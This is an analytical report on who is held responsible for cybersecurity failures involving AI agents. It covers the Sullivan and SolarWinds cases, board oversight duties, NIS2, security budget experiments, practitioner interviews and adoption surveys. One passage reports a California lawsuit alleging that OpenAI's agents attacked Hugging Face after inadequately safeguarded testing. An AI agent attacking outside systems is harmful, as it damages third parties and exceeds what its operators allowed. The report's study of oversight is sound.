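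Whether a technology officer leaves after a breach seems to depend on its cause. Banker and Feng (2019), in *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, found that a breach caused by a system deficiency made a chief information officer 72% more likely to leave. They found no such link for breaches caused by fraud or human error. This is some evidence that boards don't simply dismiss the nearest technical executive. But chief information officers run all of a company's technology, and a chief information security officer, with a narrower job and less standing, might fare worse. A prompt injection would also be hard to classify, because the model's weakness, its permissions and a clerk who approved a payment could all have contributed.

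CISOs report more responsibility without matching control. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, October 2026) describes a survey by the security company Trellix of 600 CISOs at firms with more than 1,000 employees. Most respondents counted AI agents as insiders. When asked about insider incidents, 92% said their accountability had grown in the past year, 74% said their board did not clearly understand the risk, and 69% worried about their own liability. The last figure doesn't show how many CISOs face a realistic chance of a lawsuit, and Trellix has a commercial interest in these concerns because it sells security products to CISOs.

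Some CISOs do get credit for adoption, however. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. It found that many CISOs were judged partly on building security into AI projects and on the business value they enabled by reducing risk. These measures resemble the bonus for safe launches in the catering example. They could also encourage a CISO to approve too much if the value appears this year and the breach comes later.

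Only 49% of the organisations had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. A CISO's influence also depends heavily on whom they report to. If their boss is the executive responsible for delivering the AI project, they must first raise any objection with the person whose deadline it threatens. Direct access to the board lets the CISO bypass that executive, though it won't help much if the board doesn't understand the objection. Deloitte recommends deciding in advance who can approve and who can pause each important use of AI, and naming separate business, technical and risk owners. In the catering firm, the head of finance would then sign for both the savings and the permissions that produce them, which makes it harder to shift the blame to the CISO.

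### The prosecution of Joe Sullivan

Security officers most often bring up the case of Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017. *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the opinion of the Ninth Circuit appeals court, describes the facts. When Sullivan joined Uber, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating a 2014 breach at the company. Sullivan gave a presentation to FTC staff and testified about Uber's data security.

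Ten days after testifying in November 2016, Sullivan learned that hackers had broken in again by the same route, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. They took records on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements that presented the theft as research under its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The agreements falsely stated that the hackers had taken no data. Sullivan hid the breach from Uber's general counsel and the FTC, and in 2017 he misled the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about it. Khosrowshahi found out, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

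In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony (knowing about a felony and concealing it). The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and declined to rehear the case that November. MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to review the conviction.

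Weak security is not an element of either crime. A CISO who loses data but tells the company's lawyers and answers regulators honestly is in a very different position from Sullivan.

Sullivan argued that the jury might have convicted him for staying silent when he had no personal duty to speak. The judges didn't decide whether such silence alone could be a crime. They held that an officer who deliberately causes a company to break its own duty to disclose can be guilty even without a personal duty, and that the jury must have found that Sullivan did this. They also rejected the argument that the agreement with the hackers made the break-in lawful after the fact, so an organisation can't turn an attack on its AI agent into authorised testing by paying the attacker to sign a contract.

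### The SEC's case against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

The case against Timothy Brown concerned conduct closer to ordinary security work. Brown was head of security at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer systems. Russian intelligence planted malicious code in Orion updates, exposing up to 18,000 customers, and SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, brought a civil suit against the company and Brown. Because the suit was civil, Brown did not face prison.

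Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024) write in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* that the SEC had never before charged a CISO individually over alleged cybersecurity violations. Their law firm had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds on behalf of business groups. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and its CISO, Brown, had misled investors about known weaknesses. It also argued that the company's poor cybersecurity broke a law requiring internal accounting controls, and that the company had failed to pass warnings up to senior managers properly.

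In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims. He ruled that accounting controls concern a company's financial accounts, and that the SEC's reading would have let it regulate padlocks on storage sheds. He also ruled that two misclassified incidents did not prove the reporting system was defective. He thought the SEC was relying on hindsight, because the early incidents had not looked important at the time.

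One fraud claim survived, over a detailed "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website that said the company limited employees' access and enforced a password policy. The SEC alleged that the company gave employees administrator rights almost indiscriminately and used the password "solarwinds123" on one server, and that both the company and Brown knew about the problems. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish them.

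No court will decide the SEC's remaining claims against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer (CISO), Timothy G. Brown. In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), but in November they agreed to drop the case permanently instead. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases, so CISOs can't safely assume that the SEC will never bring a similar case.

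The surviving claim gives companies a reason to be vague about their security. The judge dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their praise of SolarWinds' security was too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to avoid specific statements, which would leave customers knowing even less. But a company whose controls work can publish specific statements that a careless competitor would be afraid to copy. For an AI agent, "no agent can change a supplier's bank details" is more useful to a buyer than "we take security seriously" because someone can test it and a court can enforce it.

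### Directors' duty to oversee risk

Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf for harming it. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the duty to oversee risk is named after the Caremark case. Under this duty, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces.

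Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, and they have fared badly in those about cybersecurity. In 2021 a Delaware judge wrote that the hotel company Marriott, which had suffered a huge data breach, "was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". Shareholders had to show that the directors deliberately failed to act, not just that their efforts were flawed (Troutman Pepper, 2021). SolarWinds' shareholders lost in September 2022. Shareholders must usually ask the board to bring the suit unless asking would be pointless, and Sullivan & Cromwell (2022) reports that these plaintiffs did not give specific enough reasons for not asking. The Delaware Supreme Court later upheld the dismissal.

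The standard plaintiffs must meet may be getting stricter. In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed all the oversight claims against Boeing's directors and employees, according to Nelles, Traps and colleagues. Suits over other kinds of risk have gone further. Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al* describes a September 2025 ruling that let most claims proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug maker that had received repeated warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration. The first oversight case to reach trial concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell, and the trial ended in March 2026. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win.

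The Teligent case suggests how regulation could strengthen this duty. Directors would struggle to claim they saw no warning after a regulator told their company in writing that it was breaking a rule. A CISO's memo that an agent has "elevated risk" is easier to misread or forget. Specific rules for AI agents, with inspections, would give directors clearer warnings that are riskier to ignore.

Officers can also owe a duty of oversight. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Delaware judge in 2023 declined to dismiss a claim that the McDonald's executive in charge of human resources had breached this duty. By the same reasoning, a shareholder might sue a CISO who knowingly ignored warnings about an AI agent, but would have to show bad faith.

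Even a successful derivative suit would do little for outsiders, because any damages go to the company. The unpaid supplier in the catering example would get nothing. The duty may also encourage boards to collect reports more than to check controls. A board that receives a quarterly slide about AI risk has evidence of a good-faith effort, even if no one has tested the payment agent with a fake invoice.

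### Lawsuits over AI

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, wrote in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Shareholders have started suing over AI elsewhere, but mostly about training data. The Adobe suit concerns copyright, as does one filed on 30 June 2026 against 14 Microsoft directors and officers. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes another copyright suit, and its *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a November case that also includes claims about people's images and voiceprints. These suits could set precedents on what a board must ask about AI, but none is about a badly secured agent.

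Two US states have sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Texas filed a consumer protection suit in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

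The California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in November 2026, is the suit closest to agent security. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July as a result. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that is true, the culture reflected the chief executive's side of the conflict with security officers, on a much larger scale. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed parties. The suit names no executive, so any penalty might fall on the company alone.

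### Laws that make managers answerable

The European Union's NIS2 directive makes managers responsible for cybersecurity at many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Under Article 20, an organisation's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation, and members of that body must take training. National law must make it possible to hold them liable for the organisation's violations. For the most important organisations, Article 32 lets authorities seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from managerial functions if other enforcement has failed.

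These rules place responsibility on the people who control the budget. Under Article 20, a chief executive can't delegate security to a CISO and leave the CISO to take the blame. The board must also approve specific measures, which is a stricter duty than Delaware's requirement to have a reporting system. But approval can become a formality too. If the catering firm had to follow the directive, its directors could approve a 60-page policy without learning that the payment agent can edit bank details.

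A ban on running a company also has an advantage over damages, because it is a threat even to the managers of a start-up too poor to pay for the harm it causes.

### Who pays the legal bills

Legal action can be expensive even for a security officer who is cleared. SolarWinds stood by Brown, but he still had "very large legal bills" and needed a personal attorney, he told The Record in *SolarWinds security chief on the risks and rewards of being a CISO*. He advises CISOs to ask their employers what would happen in a similar case. An employer can promise to cover an officer's legal costs (indemnification) and can buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. CISOs should check that the policy covers them, because having "chief" in a job title doesn't necessarily make someone an officer under the contract.

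This cover may not extend to AI-related claims. The D&O Diary reports that some insurers have written exclusions for such claims, although strong competition among insurers currently makes these hard to impose on customers. If the exclusions spread, a CISO could be covered for a claim over a stolen laptop but not for one over a payment that an AI agent sent to the wrong person.

Insurance also weakens any deterrent effect of liability, because someone else pays. But without insurance, careful people have more reason to turn the job down. A sensible compromise is for insurance to cover the cost of defending honest decisions, while people pay for their own proven fraud.

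### Does personal liability make managers more careful?

The best argument for personal liability is that it changes the decision-maker's incentives. If the catering firm's chief executive faced a further 20% chance of losing €100,000 by launching early, the expected cost would rise from €4,000 to €24,000, more than the €20,000 bonus. Brown himself suspects that the SEC wanted a public case that would push executives and boards to discuss security more. According to TechTarget's *Watch your words*, he gives the agency "a little bit of grace" for that.

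Nobody has shown that the Sullivan conviction or the SolarWinds suit reduced breaches at companies. A useful study would compare similar companies across EU countries, which are bringing Article 20 into force at different times, and would test the companies' security controls as well as count their policies.

The opposing argument is that liability leads security staff to protect themselves. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage CISOs from recording weaknesses. Judge Engelmayer saw a related problem in the SEC's case, which accused Brown of hiding risks from senior management but based other claims on evidence that he had repeatedly raised risks with them.

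Brown's account is the most detailed evidence for this side. At a security conference in 2026, he said that investigators treated jokes and casual messages as suspicious and questioned ordinary phrases such as "continuous improvement". He also said that one audit had found five wrong access settings and 30,000 correct ones, and that the SEC called the five a systemic issue. Brown was a defendant, however, and the SEC described far worse access problems. He and a colleague now advise companies to adopt policies on what staff write and to monitor internal channels. That might prevent misunderstandings, but it could also keep an engineer from writing that the payment agent is unsafe.

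He said that saying nothing after the attack would have been safest for his own liability but would probably have put SolarWinds out of business. He told The Record that the company kept a 97% renewal rate, which he attributed to its openness. Silence may protect an officer at the expense of the firm, which is another example of the agency problem, caused here partly by the law.

There is even less evidence that fear of liability leads to resignations. CyberScoop's *SolarWinds CISO says security execs are 'nervous' about individual liability* reports anxiety and distraction, and the Trellix survey also measured worry, but neither counts people who left because of it. Brown was still SolarWinds' CISO in 2025, with the SEC's case pending, and called the job one of the best in the world.

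Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of liability as the same. Sullivan was convicted of hiding a breach from investigators, a risk that a CISO can avoid by telling the truth. But if a CISO could be punished because an internal memo described a weakness that attackers later used, it would be safer not to write the memo. For the payment agent, a good rule would protect the CISO who warned in December that the agent could change bank details, and would require whoever read the warning and launched anyway to explain that decision.

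## Experiments and interviews on how security decisions are made

The Gordon-Loeb model assumes that a firm can work out how much security to buy. Researchers have tested how well people spend imaginary security budgets, and have interviewed staff about the decisions they face at work. The budget experiments predate AI agents, and the interviews are recent and mostly deal with AI.

In a game, researchers can give all players the same budget, expose them to similar attacks, and see whose choices turn out better. If they also vary one thing at random, such as the size of a fine, they can test whether it affects people's choices. Interviews can reveal details that a game leaves out, such as who objected to a purchase and who went ahead with it anyway. Neither method shows how common a practice is, because the groups studied are small and often consist of volunteers or the researchers' own contacts.

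### Experience and results in budget games

*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) reports an experiment in which 38 professionals and 29 master's students managed security for an imaginary company. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in IT and cybersecurity, and the students had none. In each of five simulated years, players decided how much of the IT budget to spend on preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks, up to 5% for each. Money spent on security could not earn profit, and the player with the highest total profit would win a prize.

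Protection in the game builds up slowly. Systems become vulnerable at a rate proportional to 1/(C + 1), where C is the accumulated prevention capability, so returns diminish much as in the Gordon-Loeb model. The share of profit lost is the square root of the share of systems under attackers' control, so one compromised system in 100 costs 10% of profit and 25 cost half. Players who invest early earn less at first but more later, while those who wait for an attack before investing get their protection too late.

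Players first spent ten minutes on a version in which attacks always came at the same times, so they could learn by replaying it. They then spent ten minutes on a version with random attacks. Over 1,479 runs, the professionals' best results did not differ significantly from the students' in either version.

Jalali also concludes that the professionals learned from practice and the students didn't, but the evidence is weak. It rests on the correlation between how many times people played and their best score. The students' correlations were slightly higher (0.39 and 0.34, against 0.35 and 0.32), though Jalali reports only the professionals' as statistically significant. Besides, the best of twelve scores will usually beat the best of six even if the player has learned nothing.

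With so few players, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large advantage from experience. A much larger set of games points to the same conclusion. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021) analysed 208 sessions of Decisions & Disruptions, a tabletop game in which teams defend a small hydroelectric company. A national public organisation ran the sessions over 16 months for 948 players, including police officers, civil servants, bankers and security specialists. Teams receive $100,000 in each of four rounds. The 15 available defences cost $500,000 in total, so no team can buy them all, and which attacks succeed depends on what the team has bought.

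About 30% of the teams went bust. The others lost an average of $165,000. No professional background made a significant difference, and mixed teams did no better than teams from a single profession. Of the 44 teams that included a board-level executive, 38% went bust, but the higher rate could easily be due to chance.

The 35 teams made up only of security specialists went bust less often (20%) but lost slightly more when they survived ($174,000). This too could be due to chance, but with only 35 teams, a real advantage of ten percentage points could also go undetected. Such an advantage would matter because the worst failures often hurt outsiders most.

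Neither game shows that expertise is useless, because players choose between broad options such as "firewall" and "training". The games don't test a specialist's skill in configuring a firewall or limiting an agent's permissions. The designers also decided which choices would succeed. The version that Shreeve and colleagues studied follows the priorities of Cyber Essentials, a British government security scheme.

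Still, the results cast some doubt on the idea that a firm will spend its security budget well once it has hired an experienced CISO. This suggests that a required list of basic controls might save firms from their own mistakes, which would be a reason to regulate even without externalities. But the officials who write the list could make the same mistakes and impose them on every firm.

### Familiar tools and fear of blame

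The researchers could transcribe recordings of only eight teams, all made up of security specialists. Just one worked out systematically who might attack the company and how. Most bought firewalls early without discussing what the firewalls would do for this company. "But you've got to have a Firewall, haven't you?" one player said. Teams also preferred buying new equipment to updating what the company already had. After an attack, some rushed into expensive purchases and others carried on as before.

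One team in the game was choosing between two firewalls and a pair of assessments that would identify the company's weaknesses and likely attackers. A player imagined that an attack would come in the first quarter and her boss would notice that she had no firewalls. Buying a firewall is safe for her because nobody will blame her for it, whether or not it is the best use of the money. This is only one remark in a game, but it shows the same motive that could lead the catering firm's compliance staff to prefer the control with the best records.

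### Fines in the game and in practice

The organisers raised some of the game's fines to reflect the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The fine for having no firewall at the power plant after two rounds rose from $50,000 to $150,000, and a penalty for failing to upgrade the server rose from $1 million to $5 million. Shreeve and colleagues found no significant difference between what teams bought in the 75 games with the old fines and in the 133 games with the new ones.

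The game can't test whether fines change decisions. The researchers did not assign teams to the two versions at random. More importantly, teams learn about a fine only after making the choice that triggers it, so the fine can't deter that choice. The $5 million penalty comes at the end of the last round, when there is nothing left to buy.

Some professionals doubt that real fines are large enough. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose AI-related jobs ranged from cybersecurity to customer support. Seven thought that fines and orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat, but five of the seven also worried that fines were too low or not effective enough. Some favoured banning the offending activity, because companies can treat a fine as an acceptable cost. The interviewers did not check these opinions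 against companies' behaviour.

### Pressure to adopt AI

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, and four were CISOs. The interviews covered the use of language models for security work, such as summarising threat reports or sorting alerts. Participants generally rated over-reliance on the model highest of five risks the interviewers listed. Most wanted humans to keep making the important decisions.

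Many wanted to adopt the models anyway. One engineer called the pressure "immense" and compared the situation to a train moving at full speed. Some of the pressure comes from the commercial race to release products. Participants also argued that defenders have to keep up with attackers who use AI. If they are right, delaying adoption also creates a security risk.

The same trade-off came up in smaller decisions. One analyst thought it too risky to let a model act on an alert automatically. Another thought waiting was riskier, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The CISOs considered automation essential because there were so many alerts. One CISO, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to help handle alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

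These CISOs sound very different from the one in the catering firm, who had strong reasons to ask for another review. One likely explanation is that the catering firm's savings went to the finance department, while these CISOs run the department that saves the time. However, Thurner and colleagues did not design the study to compare roles, and they recruited people who already used language models. They also asked participants to sketch an ideal workflow that used a model, which may have encouraged enthusiasm.

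Companies that build software with AI agents seem more hesitant. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. In everyday work, seven of the companies used only AI assistants, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 had experimental systems more advanced than those they used in production. The main obstacles were that agents lacked the company's internal knowledge and that their output was hard to verify.

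One company in a safety-regulated industry had built a group of AI agents that assessed the dangers of possible malfunctions. To use them for safety work, the company needed documented limits on their behaviour, which it couldn't produce for a system that may answer the same question differently each time. In this case regulation seems to have slowed adoption considerably. The interviews don't show whether the delay prevented any harm.

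Other precautions served the companies' own interests, which fits Choi's point that firms can have selfish reasons to pay for controls. To protect confidential data, some ran smaller models on their own computers and accepted that these were less capable than the large cloud models. One of these companies still reported that agents had cut the time needed to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

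The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, included interviews with people at 44 British organisations, including smaller ones, in October and November 2025. In some organisations, staff wanted AI tools as soon as possible while the security team was more cautious. One small utilities or production business ran only a tightly restricted chatbot on its website. An interviewee at a small administrative firm wanted AI to have something like an accountant's qualification before giving it access to the firm's spreadsheets.

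Some hesitant organisations were waiting for stronger, up-to-date regulation, and a large travel company called for a standard government framework. Clear rules could speed up adoption at these firms, though unclear rules may slow it. Thurner and colleagues found that one participant in the EU believed there were no regulations on using language models, while another considered the regulations "showstoppers".

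Time spent testing can also win over sceptics. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers spent six months in a multinational company's security operations centre. They worked alongside the analysts and built language-model tools with them for tasks such as writing database queries and finding the cause of an incident. The 18 participants included the CISO. The analysts were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly after rounds of testing and changes. The researchers could observe daily work instead of relying only on what people told them, but they studied a single company and judged tools they had helped to build.

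### Safeguards that people recommend but don't use

Nearly all participants in the security operations study suggested having the model look up relevant documents before answering, which should reduce false statements, but only one reported doing this. Participants also proposed training a model further on their own data, but none had done it. They recommended running models on the organisation's own computers to prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models at work. One CISO said that employees sent data to their private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT, which is an example of shadow AI.

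Thurner and colleagues reasonably worry that competition will push organisations to adopt language models before they have adequate safeguards. However, the study covers document retrieval and further training, which mainly make a model more accurate, so it doesn't directly show that firms neglect agent-level controls such as least privilege or isolated execution. Some participants also lacked the data and expertise for further training, which is different from being unwilling to pay for it.

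Participants reported using two safeguards. Experienced staff checked the model's output before anyone acted on it, and some organisations kept each customer's data separate. Both came from established security practice, so they required few new skills or systems. Most safeguards that did require them were still only planned.

Human checking may not last, however. One security operations manager said that after the model does well for a while, someone could skip a review, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output. They blamed time pressure and exhaustion, among other things, and some thought that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One CISO asked whether the analyst, the manager, the CISO or the vendor is responsible if the model makes a mistake.

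Software companies have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since human review becomes harder to keep up as AI agents produce more work. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues report that all four companies using agents for limited tasks required a person to verify the results, and one safety-regulated company required two people to review code.

### Buying from suppliers that nobody can check

A medium-sized British wholesale or retail business moved its customer records to new software that did not support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An interviewee quoted by DSIT and the Home Office had pointed this out when the project began, but the business adopted the software anyway. The interviewee called this "a little bit disappointing".

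The account shows how little an objection can achieve when the person raising it can't stop the project. It doesn't explain why this objection failed. The software may have been cheaper or better in other ways, and managers may have considered the risk and accepted it.

Some buyers can't verify the security of the services they rely on. Ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance. One could test the security of their own systems but not that of the data centres they relied on, even by visiting them. This person therefore didn't know whether the AI systems their company sold were secure, and couldn't assure clients that they were.

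The supplier may know just as little about its customers. A large British company that houses clients' computers told the government's interviewers that it provides electricity, cooling and possibly a network connection, but has nothing to do with what the machines run. "It could be unspeakably awful, but it's not our business," the interviewee said. The owner of a tool server could say the same of the AI agents that connect to it.

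Certificates are meant to help buyers, and one large property company in the UK interviews requires new suppliers to have one that was independently tested. But McCormack and colleagues heard that employees' bonuses often depend on the company being certified, which gives staff a reason to do the minimum or even lie. Participants also described auditors who discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve. These serious allegations come from very few people, and the researchers did not investigate them. Five participants wanted certificates or assessments to be based on measurements or real-time tests, which would come closer to showing that a control works.

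Some senior managers may care mainly about appearances. An interviewee at a small UK professional services firm doubted that its leaders thought about security at all: "they just want to tell clients we are secure". The chief executive of a different firm had started asking many questions after a well-publicised attack on another company. For other firms the obstacle is money. A small health and social care business said it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers. A fine would do little to improve security at such a firm, but a subsidy or a cheaper control might help.

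### An experiment on human approval

Several of these interviews raise the question of whether people keep checking AI output carefully, and an experiment could help answer it. Thurner and colleagues propose having senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without help from a model. Researchers would vary whether the model gives its reasoning, its sources or its level of confidence. Many participants wanted explanations so they could check the answers, but one warned that a model can argue persuasively even when it is wrong, so explanations might make people less careful.

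A similar test would suit the catering firm's payment agent. Researchers could recruit clerks from many firms and randomly assign half to approve all 1,200 monthly payments and half to check only the 90 that are large or involve changed bank details. They would plant the same few forged invoices in both sets, then compare how many each group caught and how long the work took. To see whether personal penalties make people more careful, they could also tell a random half of each group that missing a forgery would reduce their pay.

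## Surveys of how many organisations have adopted controls

Interviews can show why one British business bought customer software without multi-factor authentication, but it takes a survey to estimate how many others would have done the same. In one survey, 24% of organisations reported having some process for managing the security of their AI. In another, 64% did. Both figures can be right, because the researchers asked different people different questions, but nobody checked the answers in either survey.

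### The UK's official survey

The annual survey by DSIT and the Home Office is the most careful of these. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses for it, nearly all by telephone. Ipsos picked the businesses at random from a business database and asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. It weighted the answers to match the UK's businesses by size, sector and region.

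The survey by DSIT and the Home Office included questions about AI for the first time. They report that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Another 45% thought AI had no relevance to them. Interviewers asked only the first three groups, 31% of businesses, whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes" to manage the risks of using AI. Of those asked, 24% said yes, 38% said not yet, 31% had no plans, and the rest didn't know.

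The 24% is a share of only those businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI. Out of every 100 UK businesses, 69 were doing none of these, about 7 had security practices for AI, 12 might introduce some within a year, 10 had no plans to, and 2 were unsure. The UK has 1.4 million employers, so the 7% amounts to roughly 100,000 businesses. Charities gave similar answers, and 27% of a slightly smaller group said they had such practices.

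The published results also make the 38% sound more committed than their interview answers were. DSIT and the Home Office describe these businesses as planning to introduce such practices in the next 12 months, but the answer interviewers recorded was "No – but we may implement these in the next 12 months". A business owner who had never thought about the matter before the call could easily have chosen that answer.

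For the whole sample, the published margin of error on a result near 30% is ±2.4 percentage points, so the true share of businesses using or considering AI is probably between 29% and 33%. The 24% is based on fewer answers. A rough calculation from the published sample sizes puts its margin at about 4 points and the margin on the 7% at about 1.4 points.

Larger businesses were more likely to use AI tools. The share was 39% among medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 45% among large ones (250 or more). The main results don't break the 24% down by size, and a figure for large businesses would be imprecise. The sample included 155 of them, of which about 70 would have been using AI, and a percentage based on 70 answers can be off by 12 points.

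Margins of error account for random sampling error, but not for bias from businesses that refused to take part or didn't answer the phone. Only 7% of the businesses Ipsos tried gave a full interview, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible numbers. The adjusted rate was 27% in the last survey before the pandemic. If businesses that are careful about security are more willing to be interviewed about it, the 24% figure is too high. DSIT and the Home Office also acknowledge that respondents may give answers that make their organisation look good, which would inflate the figure further.

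*UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that security specialists questioned whether businesses were responding adequately to AI-driven threats. But a low figure doesn't prove neglect, because four out of five UK employers have fewer than ten staff, and a firm of that size that uses a chatbot to draft letters may not need an AI security process. The survey also suggests that most breaches cost businesses little. Among businesses that had experienced a breach or attack, the median business estimated that its most disruptive one cost £0, and only about 5% put the cost above £4,000. The Gordon-Loeb model predicts that firms expecting such small losses will spend little on protection. These estimates cover only the businesses' own costs, though, so they leave out most of the harm to customers and suppliers.

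### The World Economic Forum's survey

In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with the consulting company Accenture, 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". This included 40% who said their organisation reviewed tools periodically and 24% who said it reviewed them once. Another 29% said it had no such process, and 7% didn't know.

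The 804 respondents came from 92 countries, and World Economic Forum staff screened them for their qualifications. The respondents included 316 CISOs, 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives. The description of the method mentions neither random selection nor weighting, so the results describe the respondents, and perhaps others like them, but are not an estimate for the world's organisations.

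The share of respondents who said yes rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The World Economic Forum calls this a near doubling, although 64 is about 1.7 times 37. The difference between the two groups of respondents is a bigger problem. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) reports only 321 qualified respondents for the earlier survey. If the second group included more people from large, well-protected companies, the percentage would have risen even if no company had changed anything.

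Suppose that in both years 80% of large organisations and 20% of small ones assessed their AI tools. For a change in the sample alone to raise the total from 37% to 64%, the share of large organisations in it would have to rise from 28% to 73%. That would be a remarkable change for a survey repeated with similar methods, so a good part of the rise is probably real, at least among the sort of organisation that answers the survey. Measuring how much would require following the same organisations from one year to the next.

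### From 24% to 64%

The two surveys took place at almost the same time, but their results differ by 40 points. The British figure includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet, but this explains little of the difference. Even if every business that said yes was already using AI tools, the share among users would be about 35%.

Size matters much more. The catering firm, with 400 employees, counts as a large business in the British survey but would be small in the World Economic Forum's comparisons by headcount, where small organisations have up to 1,000 employees.

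Both surveys included a similar question about suppliers, which gives a rough idea of how much firm size could explain. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 66% of organisations said they evaluated the security of their suppliers. In the British survey, only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, but 48% of large businesses had. Counting only large British businesses therefore narrows the gap between the surveys from 51 percentage points to 18. If AI follows the same pattern, firm size would account for more than half of the difference between 24% and 64%.

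Who answered each survey probably explains some of the rest. Surveys of CISOs leave out organisations without one, and about half of the large organisations in Deloitte's survey had none. These surveys therefore select companies that already take security fairly seriously. In Britain's smallest businesses, the respondent was most often the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager, and was in an IT job in only 3% of cases.

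The questions also differ. The British one is about practices specific to AI, while a company could answer yes to the other because it sends the same questionnaire to all its software suppliers, including those that supply AI. Checking a tool before deployment is also a narrower task than managing its risks in use. For example, a company can give an AI agent broader permissions after the agent has passed its review.

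Neither question measures whether the controls work. The catering firm could truthfully answer yes to both if all it had done was write a policy on its payment agent and read the vendor's security brochure before buying.

### How quickly ordinary controls spread

The British survey has included questions about AI only once, so it can't show a trend. It has covered older protections for years, and their adoption is a reasonable guide to how AI controls might spread without stronger pressure.

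DSIT and the Home Office track how many businesses report basic technical controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. The share with controls in all five was 29% in 2020/2021, 21% in 2024/2025, and 24% a year later. Any IT supplier can install these familiar protections, but five years of publicity about cyber attacks did not raise the share of businesses that have them all.

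Individual controls can spread faster. The share of businesses requiring two-factor authentication rose from 40% to 47% in a year, mostly because the smallest businesses caught up slightly with larger ones. Among large businesses, the share was already 90%. But the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber security risks rose from 41% to 48% and then fell back to 41%, which is a good reason not to rely too much on a single year's rise, including the one from 37% to 64%.

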